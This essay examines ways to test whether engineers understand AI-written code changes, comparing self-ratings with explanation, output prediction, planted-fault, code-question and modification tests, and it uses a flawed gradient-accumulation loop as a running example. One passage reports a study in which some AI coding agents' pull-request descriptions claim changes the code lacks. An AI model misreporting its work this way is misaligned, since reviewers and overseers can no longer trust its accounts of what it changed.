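Her average confidence is 75% and she gets 50% right, so her bias is 0.25. Her ratings need no conversion, because a confidence of 60% means she expects to be right six times out of ten. The four ratings are also more informative than their average, because she was less sure of the two answers she got wrong. A colleague helping her would know to start with the last two questions. If she had instead rated her overall understanding at 5.5 out of 7, which also converts to 0.75, the colleague wouldn't know where to start.

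This advantage depends on her being less sure when she is wrong, and people often aren't. The 86 programmers who judged assertions rated their confidence in each one. Their ratings averaged close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so asking about each item separately didn't show which judgements to distrust.

Asking people how confident they are question by question can also make them look more overconfident. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues reported in 1991 that people were, on average, too confident about their individual answers to general knowledge questions. But when asked how many of the last 50 they had got right, they gave estimates that were close to the truth or a little low. A team that wants the smallest bias might therefore ask a reviewer how many of twenty questions she expects to get right, though it wouldn't learn which ones she doubts.

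Separate estimates also allow feedback. Wilson cites a 2019 experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, in which people learned how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. Their later confidence judgements improved more than those of people who learned only how accurate they had been, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of task. These were laboratory tasks, not code reviews, but a team could give similar feedback. After a few months, an engineer might see that she was right about 60% of the time when she had said 90%.

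Four answers are far too few for this, since anyone can get two questions wrong on a given day. Someone also has to write good questions and know the answers. As with the question about parts, some of the benefit may come from the questions themselves. A reviewer who had never thought about dropped connections will think about them when she reads the fourth question, however she rates her confidence.

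### When everyone's rating falls by the same amount

Of these formats, only delaying the rating has good evidence of improving resolution, and that evidence comes from studies using words and texts. Showing people sample explanations, asking them about parts or asking them to explain how something works may mostly lower their ratings. If everyone's rating falls by the same amount, the effect on accuracy is easy to calculate.

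Taking an amount c off every rating reduces the bias by exactly c. The correlation doesn't change, because each rating stays the same distance from the average:

(rating − c) − (mean rating − c) = rating − mean rating

Whether lowering people's ratings makes them more accurate depends on how much too high they were to begin with. In Wilson's first experiment, the average rating fell by 0.72 of a point, or 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale. A reduction of that size would have cut the bias of the invented panel of five engineers from 0.26 to 0.14. But when Oertel and colleagues compared people's ratings of AI-assisted programs with the share of faults they found, the bias was only about 0.02. Lowering those ratings by 0.12 would have changed the bias to about −0.10, so people who had judged themselves about right on average would have underrated themselves.

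Even for the panel, the lead can't accept engineer C, who met the standard, and reject engineer B, who didn't, by reducing all the ratings uniformly, because B and C gave themselves the same rating. To tell them apart, the lead would have to ask a question that C can answer and B can't.

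## Tests that replace self-ratings

A question that C can answer and B can't must be about the change itself, and someone must be able to check the answer. Such a question is a small demonstration test, in which an engineer shows understanding by explaining the code, predicting what it will do, finding its faults or modifying it. The result depends on the task, because an engineer may be able to explain a function and still not know what it does with an unusual input.

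### A training loop that reports 3.0

Suppose a team asks an AI agent to add gradient accumulation to the program that trains its language model. In each round of training, the program takes a batch of text and measures the loss, which is how badly the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word). It then calculates the gradient, which is how to adjust the model to reduce the loss. Large batches give steadier gradients but may not fit in memory. With gradient accumulation, the program processes several small batches in turn, adds up their gradients and adjusts the model only once, as if it had processed one large batch.

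The agent's code takes the average loss within each small batch and then averages those averages. If the first batch has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and the second has 300 tokens with a mean loss of 4.0, the two possible calculations give different results:

agent's code: (2.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 3.0

mean per token: (100 × 2.0 + 300 × 4.0) / 400 = 3.5

One large batch of all 400 tokens would give 3.5. The agent's code weights the two batches equally, so a token in the short batch counts three times as much as a token in the long one. The gradients are distorted in the same way. The code doesn't crash, and it would pass a test with two batches of 200 tokens, because both calculations then give 3.0. People make this mistake too, and in October 2024 Hugging Face corrected a similar one in Transformers, its widely used library for language models.

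An engineer who approves the change might say, "It simulates a larger batch." That is true and shows functional understanding, but she could say the same of a correct version.

### Explaining the code that is there

The most direct test is to have the engineer explain the change step by step and mark her explanation against the code. The marker should write a key before reading any answers. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* describes a key for a program that counts the words in a text. People earned a third of the marks for each of three points: the program counts how often words occur, it prints each different word, and it prints the count beside the word. The paper also recommends having several judges and an agreed way to settle disputes.

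That key gives points for knowing what the program does. A test of mechanistic understanding needs a key that covers the steps in between, like the one in *Beyond the Prompt*, which Yunhan Qiao, Summit Haque and Christopher Hundhausen published in September 2026. They scored developers' accounts of how they had worked with the AI on one rubric (0 to 3 points) and their explanations of the submitted solution on another (0 to 4 points). The second rubric is easy to apply to the training loop, as in the invented answers below.

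| Points | What the explanation contains | An answer about the training loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about how the solution works | "It simulates a larger batch." |
| 1 | A central mechanism that is wrong | "It adds up the loss of every token and divides by the number of tokens." |
| 2 | An important error, or no central mechanism | "It runs the batches one at a time and updates the model at the end." |
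| 3 | The central mechanism, with little detail | "It averages the loss in each batch, then averages those averages." |
| 4 | Several mechanisms, covering much of the change | The same, with when it clears the old gradients and when it updates the model |

The answer about dividing by the number of tokens describes well how gradient accumulation should work, and a marker who knows the technique but hasn't read the code might give it full marks. But an engineer can give a general answer like this from the function's name, the agent's summary or an old lecture, and it will match the code only if the code is correct. If such answers earned credit, engineers could pass without reading the change, and the test would be least reliable when the code was wrong.

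The agent's summary may not even match the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that some descriptions claim changes that the code doesn't contain. Only 1.7% of the pull requests had a highly inconsistent description, but an engineer who based her explanation on one of those could describe a change that was never made.

Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen tried their rubrics on ten developers with an average of six and a half years of professional experience. The developers used GitHub Copilot to add a tournament-creation wizard to a golf application of about 67,000 lines that none of them had seen before. They had up to two hours and 15 minutes for six tasks, with 136 automated tests. After each task, they explained their process and their solution.

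The researchers divided the developers at the median, first by tests passed and then by understanding, which was scored from their explanations of the first two tasks. Eight of the ten developers were in the same half on both measures. The other two were in the upper half on one and the lower half on the other. One passed 112 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for understanding, and said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." The other passed 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding.

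If test results and explanations were unrelated, at least eight of the ten developers would be in the same half on both measures about 10% of the time, so the agreement is weak evidence that they are related. "Low" understanding is also relative, since the four developers in the lower half on both measures averaged 8.5 of 14 points, compared with 10.8 for the four in the upper half on both. Up to six of the 14 points were for describing the process, so a developer could score 10 with only half the points for the solution.

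The developer who scored 0 readily admitted not understanding the code, so a self-rating would probably have shown the same thing. The explanation test is more useful for an engineer who mistakenly believes that the loop divides by the number of tokens, because she would not know to report the mistake in a self-rating.

The main difficulty is finding a marker who knows the code well enough to recognise a wrong mechanism, and for an AI-written change there may be no such person yet. The test can also overrate a fluent writer who hides a missing step, or underrate a clumsy one who leaves out something she knows. Even an engineer who gives a correct account may miss the problem. She could say that the code averages the averages without realising that this matters when the batches differ in length.

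### Predicting what the code will do

In a prediction test, an engineer says what the code will do with a particular input, and then somebody runs it, so nobody has to judge her wording. For the two batches of 100 and 300 tokens, an engineer who has followed the code will predict a loss of 3.0, while one who reasons from what gradient accumulation should do will predict 3.5. The lead can then increase the second batch to 700 tokens and keep its mean loss the same. The code still outputs 3.0, although the mean per token rises to 3.75. Like the diagnostic questions in the 2002 experiments, a prediction question is hard to answer from general knowledge.

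Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, used prediction to test 32 students who had completed one programming course. The students first read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read a function written by the model Code Llama and predicted what it would return for the same inputs. Half the functions were faulty, and the researchers had warned the students that there might be faults.

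One function was supposed to reverse the letters of each word in a list and then sort the list. For "ab" and "ca", it should return "ac" and "ba". A faulty version reversed each word's letters again after sorting, so it returned "ca" and "ab". A student who predicted "ac" and "ba" for this version would be describing the intended function.

Students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the functions. Of the 32 students, 29 at least once predicted the same output for a function as for its description when the function did something else. Zi and colleagues think the students often assumed that the code was correct. But 18 reported unfamiliar features of Python, so some may have relied on the description because they couldn't follow the code. Engineers should have less trouble with Python, so they could make such errors at a very different rate.

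A prediction test can also fail someone who has noticed a problem. Half of the students reported at least one function that looked wrong to them but whose output they couldn't work out. A reviewer in that position would get the prediction wrong but have good reason to withhold approval.

*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for using prediction instead of ratings. Five professional engineers ranked eight Java methods by how hard they were to understand, and revised their rankings over three rounds after seeing one another's reasons. The researchers compared this ranking with 14 measures from 44 students. The time students took to predict outputs matched the engineers' ranking best, and the correctness of their predictions also matched it well. Students' ratings and written summaries matched it only weakly.

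But this experiment ranked pieces of code, not people. If 44 students take a long time over a method, it is probably hard, but a single engineer might take a long time because she is careful. So the results don't show that prediction is the best way to find out which engineers understand a change.

Prediction takes only a few minutes and is easy to mark, but it is hard to choose an input on which the code behaves differently than expected. A lead who doesn't suspect the averaging has no reason to choose batches of unequal length, though trying unusual sizes as a habit would help. An engineer with the code in front of her can also work through it line by line without seeing what the lines achieve together. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* treats prediction with the code out of sight as a test of deeper understanding.

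### Finding planted faults

Another test is to plant faults in a copy of the code and have the engineer look for them without running it. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, this test distinguished self-written, AI-assisted and unseen programs. In the training loop, one planted fault might update the model after every batch instead of after the last one. Another might remove the line that clears the old gradients, so that they carry over into the next update.

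The misplaced update is visible on the page, but an engineer can notice the missing line only if she knows it should be there. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* recommends considering this difference and warns against using purely technical faults, such as syntax errors, which people can find by scanning the code without understanding the function.

This test assumes that the original code is correct. An engineer could find both planted faults, overlook the averaging and get full marks. If she reported the averaging, a marker who relied on the key would count it as a false alarm. The team should therefore check every "wrong" answer against the code before marking it down, since it might identify a real fault that the key omits.

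A team that already knows about the averaging can correct it and then use it as the planted fault. Planting good faults requires someone who understands the code and takes longer than writing a prediction question. Tools that alter code automatically to check whether a program's tests detect the changes could reduce the work, but many of their changes would be trivial. People in the earlier experiment found some faults from memory, but that is less of a problem for a reviewer who didn't write the code.

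### Questions about one's own code

Programming teachers have long known students who hand in working code they can't explain. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) proposed having a computer analyse each student's program and generate questions about specific parts of it for the student to answer. Researchers call these "questions about learners' code".

Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, wrote such questions by hand for a Finnish online course for working adults. Some students were new to programming, and others had years of experience in the software industry. In one exercise, students wrote a program that launches three rockets, with an outer loop for the rockets and an inner loop that counts down from 5 to 0 before each launch. When the researchers asked what the inner loop does, several students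 said that it also prints "Lift off!", although that line was outside it.

About a third of the students struggled to explain their own programs. Those who correctly answered questions about their programs did better in the rest of the course, and correct answers were more closely related to later success than a working program was. This doesn't show that the questions helped them, because those with more programming experience also answered better.

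*Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, by Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), reports similar results with 291 engineering students. The students wrote a program to calculate average rainfall, then received up to three automated multiple-choice questions about it.

| Question about the student's program | Answered correctly | Median course points, correct | Median course points, wrong |
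|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these are variable names? | 86% | 5,272 | 5,603.5 |
| From which line can the program jump to this one? | 85% | 5,366 | 4,227.5 |
| What is the purpose of this line? | 96% | 5,348 | 3,941 |

The questions were simple, yet 27% of the students got at least one wrong. Those who missed the question about jumps or the one about purpose earned significantly fewer points in the course, although only ten students missed the purpose question. Being able to pick out variable names made no significant difference to points earned. Arvan and colleagues likewise found that questions about syntax were poor measures of how hard code is to understand, so a team gains little by asking them.

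Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen also describe an earlier trial with students' Java programs. Students correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the text of their programs, but fewer than half of those about what happened when the programs ran. Their average confidence was good for both kinds of question, so it was evidently a poor indication that they understood how their programs ran much less well than they understood the text.

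For the training loop, a useful question would be "By what number does the code divide the total of the batch averages?" The engineer can't get the answer, "the number of batches", from the phrase "simulates a larger batch". Once software can generate such questions, asking them takes almost no effort. But the engineer may look up the answer without considering what it means for batches of unequal size, or guess it if the question is multiple-choice.

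### Modifying the code without AI

The most demanding test is to have the engineer make a small change without AI help. For the training loop, the lead might ask her to accumulate batches until they contain at least 400 tokens and then update the model. She has to find where the code counts batches, decide when to update the model and work out what to divide by. Her version should report 3.5 on the two example batches, but it will report 3.0 if she has kept the average of averages.

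The task gives her a good chance to find the fault without mentioning it. It also tests whether she can use what she knows, which is closer to what the team will need when the loop breaks. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* notes that people told which function to change don't need to find the right place for the change or consider its effects elsewhere. The lead should therefore describe the new behaviour without saying which lines to edit.

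A modification test can easily take an hour, and a poor result is hard to interpret. The engineer may understand the loop but have forgotten the syntax she normally leaves to an agent. A good result can also mislead, because she might try one change after another until the tests pass. Several developers interviewed by Levy and Feitelson said that a good set of tests lets people change code without fully understanding it, and one called such tests an "automation of understanding". The lead can make trial and error harder by keeping the final tests hidden.

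*Echoes of AI* (2025) shows that a similar procedure is practical with professionals. Of its 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with or without AI, and then others modified the resulting code without AI. Those who worked on the AI-assisted code had no systematic advantage or disadvantage. The experiment measured how easy the code was for somebody else to change, not how well the original developers understood it. Testing their understanding would require bringing them back to modify their own code.

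### What researchers have tried on engineers

| Test | Main cost | How someone could pass without understanding | Evidence from professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A marker who knows the code | By repeating an accurate summary | Ten developers using Copilot |
| Prediction | Choosing a revealing input | By following the code line by line | Engineers ranked the code, but students took the test |
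| Planted faults | Planting realistic faults | By remembering the original lines | Some of the 35 people in one experiment |
| Questions about own code | Little, once automated | By guessing or looking up a line | Krüger and Hebig's 17 interviews, on systems from before AI assistants |
| Modification without AI | The engineer's time | By trial and error | *Echoes of AI*, on other people's code |

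Researchers have used all five tests, but nobody has validated one as a way to decide whether an engineer understands an AI-written change well enough to approve it. To do that, researchers would need to test engineers soon after they approve changes, then check whether those with higher scores were better at repairing or extending the same code months later. The best direct comparison between AI-assisted and self-written code used fault-finding, but that experiment was small and used short programs.

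The tasks most like engineering work are the ones researchers use least. Arvan and colleagues counted 37 studies in which people answered comprehension questions and 30 in which they predicted output, but only nine in which they looked for a bug and four in which they extended the code.

*Beyond the Prompt* suggests using the tests in code review, where reviewers could ask a developer to explain a central mechanism, point to the relevant lines or predict what happens in an unusual case. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen say nobody has tested whether this would add useful evidence in everyday development.

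### Explaining it back

Medicine has more experience with a routine version of the explanation test, called teach-back. A doctor or nurse asks a patient to repeat the instructions in his own words. If the patient gets something wrong, the clinician explains it again and asks again. Clinicians often present this as a check on how clearly they explained, which makes a mistake less embarrassing for the patient.

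In 2003, Dean Schillinger and colleagues reported on recorded visits by patients with diabetes. Doctors checked whether patients had understood new information in only 12 of 61 visits. Patients whose doctors did check were more likely to have better control of their blood sugar. But the researchers did not assign doctors to check, so those who did may have been better doctors in other ways.

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Aaron Fink and colleagues tested patients' understanding rather than relying on self-ratings. The trial included more than 500 patients who were about to have surgery at American veterans' hospitals. Some had to repeat back what they had learned about the operation before giving consent. They scored about 71% on a comprehension test, compared with 68% for those who followed the usual procedure, which is a real but small benefit.

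In software, a reviewer could explain a change back to its author, who would correct any mistakes and then ask again. But the medical evidence mostly concerns whether patients remember what a clinician told them. The clinician knows the right answer, while the author of an AI-written change may not. If the author also believes that the training loop divides by the number of tokens, he will accept the reviewer's wrong explanation, and both will become more confident. Teach-back therefore needs a check against the code itself, such as running the two example batches after the explanation.

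### Language models as graders

Marking explanations is slow, so teams will be tempted to give the job to a language model. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen had three models mark every explanation. Each model received the task and the developer's submitted code, and gave reasons for its mark. The final mark was the one that at least two models gave.

The models' marks largely agreed. Agreement was 0.88 for the process and 0.81 for the solution, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But whenever agreement was below 0.80, the researchers examined the disputed answers, refined the rubric and had the models mark everything again. They measured the final agreement on the same answers, so it might be lower for new ones.

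Models can also agree on a wrong mark. If all three gave a wrong explanation high marks because it was fluent, a review of disputed answers would not catch the mistake. The models' marks need to be compared with those of people who know the code, on explanations that were not used to develop the rubric.

*Can LLMs Identify Gaps and Misconceptions in Students' Code Explanations?* (2025) investigates a narrower use, finding what is missing or wrong in a student's explanation. This may be safer for a team too, because an engineer can check each problem the model reports against the code, which she can't do with a single mark.

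A team could test a grader on the five invented answers about the training loop. The grader should give no points for "It simulates a larger batch" and should prefer the plain statement about averaging averages to a polished account of dividing by tokens. The team could then repeat the test with the code hidden from the grader. If the marks hardly changed, the grader would probably be judging how plausible the explanations were in general. Prediction and modification tasks avoid most of this problem, since running the code shows whether the answer is right.

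### Prepared and rehearsed answers

An engineer who can ask an AI agent to write code can also ask it to explain the code. If the explanation is accurate, she can submit it and earn full marks without reading it. Automatic questions have the same weakness when people answer them alone. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) examined how ChatGPT answers the kind of questions teachers had devised for students, and the models available to engineers have improved greatly since. A team should assume that an agent can answer any question the team gives out in advance.

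The simplest test is a short conversation with the code on the screen and the AI assistant closed. An engineer who has memorised "it averages the averages" can repeat it, but that won't be enough to predict the result when the lead changes the second batch to 700 tokens. Follow-up questions work best when they depend on her previous answer. If she says the long batch counts for too little, the lead might ask what would happen if all the batches had the same number of tokens.

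An engineer who studies an AI explanation until she can answer new questions about the loop has learned how it works, so preparation isn't necessarily cheating. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two people who had AI write their code and then asked it questions about the code did well on a quiz they took without AI. Unexpected questions are meant to distinguish this kind of preparation from reciting.

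A test can also change what people study. If engineers know that the lead always asks what the code divides by, they will check the division and perhaps nothing else. Fixed questions are still useful as a checklist, but the scores will become a worse and worse measure of how well engineers understand the rest of the change. If the scores affect pay or promotion, engineers will have even more reason to study for the questions instead of studying the code.

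### Understanding a whole system

The tests so far concern one piece of code, but engineers also have to understand how the pieces work together. For *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 experienced developers, managers and architects about what this involves, then surveyed 56 people, including eight of the interviewees. They concluded that understanding a system includes knowing how its parts connect, how data and control move between them, and why the developers designed it that way, and that this is different from understanding more code.

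One interviewee described a tracking system that did not perform well enough because a part outside the tracking code didn't adjust the camera's exposure properly when the light changed. An engineer could have explained every line of the tracking code, the obvious place to look, without finding the problem.

The training loop has a similar dependency. Averaging the averages is harmless if every batch contains the same number of tokens, but that depends on the code that assembles the batches, which may be in another file. To test whether the engineer understands this, the lead could ask them to trace one short and one long text from the data files to the model update and say how much each contributes.

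Some of the necessary knowledge isn't in the code. The team might have decided to give every batch equal weight, in which case 3.0 would be the right answer. An engineer can't discover this by reading the loop more carefully, so she needs a design document or a colleague who remembers the decision. Survey respondents tended to agree that understanding code may require information from outside it, with an average rating of 1.86 on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

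Levy and Feitelson also asked the interviewees how they would test someone's understanding of a function. Most favoured practical tasks such as debugging it, adding a feature or describing its flow, and some suggested asking about unusual cases. One proposed asking the person how to test the function, because a good answer would identify where it might fail. The interviewees were mostly unimpressed by two methods from psychology, rewriting code from memory and filling in blanks. Their opinions are not evidence that the tests work, and nearly all of them came from a few companies in one country.

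Another interviewee thought the best method was just to ask people whether they understood. He expected them to admit what they didn't know if they had no reason to hide it. Asking would have worked with the developer who hadn't looked at any files, but it can't reveal a gap that the engineer hasn't noticed.

Not everyone needs to understand the whole system. Interviewees most often estimated that about 20% of the members of a larger team understood the system or package well, and they expected a higher share in teams of up to four. Nobody tested the team members, but the estimates suggest that a team shouldn't fail an engineer just because she has to ask a colleague about the batches. The lead should instead ask the colleague, to check that he knows the answer.

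Testing each engineer only on her own part may still miss a fault. One may know that the loop averages the averages, while another knows that the batches vary in length. Both can pass their tests, but neither will see the fault unless somebody asks a question that requires both facts. The team can check for this by having the two engineers work together to predict the result for the two unequal batches.

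### Choosing which changes to test

No team can test engineers on every change. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers who work with coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they required additional human review for high-risk changes. Teams could likewise require demonstration tests for high-risk changes, including changes to payments and others that practitioners want a person to own. Changes to the training loop belong in this group if an error in the loss could waste weeks of expensive computing before anyone notices.

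The team also needs to test reviewers on a random sample of the remaining approvals, because testing only the changes that look risky would miss risks nobody had thought of and wouldn't show how often people approve code they don't understand. If reviewers fail the test on six of 20 randomly chosen changes in a month, the best estimate of the failure rate for such approvals is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%. The team would need several months of results to tell whether the problem was getting better or worse.

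Reviewers shouldn't know beforehand which changes are in the sample, or they may read those changes more carefully than usual. To save time, the lead could begin with one prediction question and ask for a full explanation only when the answer is wrong or sounds like a guess. The lead should normally give the test before the change goes live, while the engineer can still fill a gap in her understanding. Repeating it six months later would show whether anyone on the team still understands the code when it needs repair.
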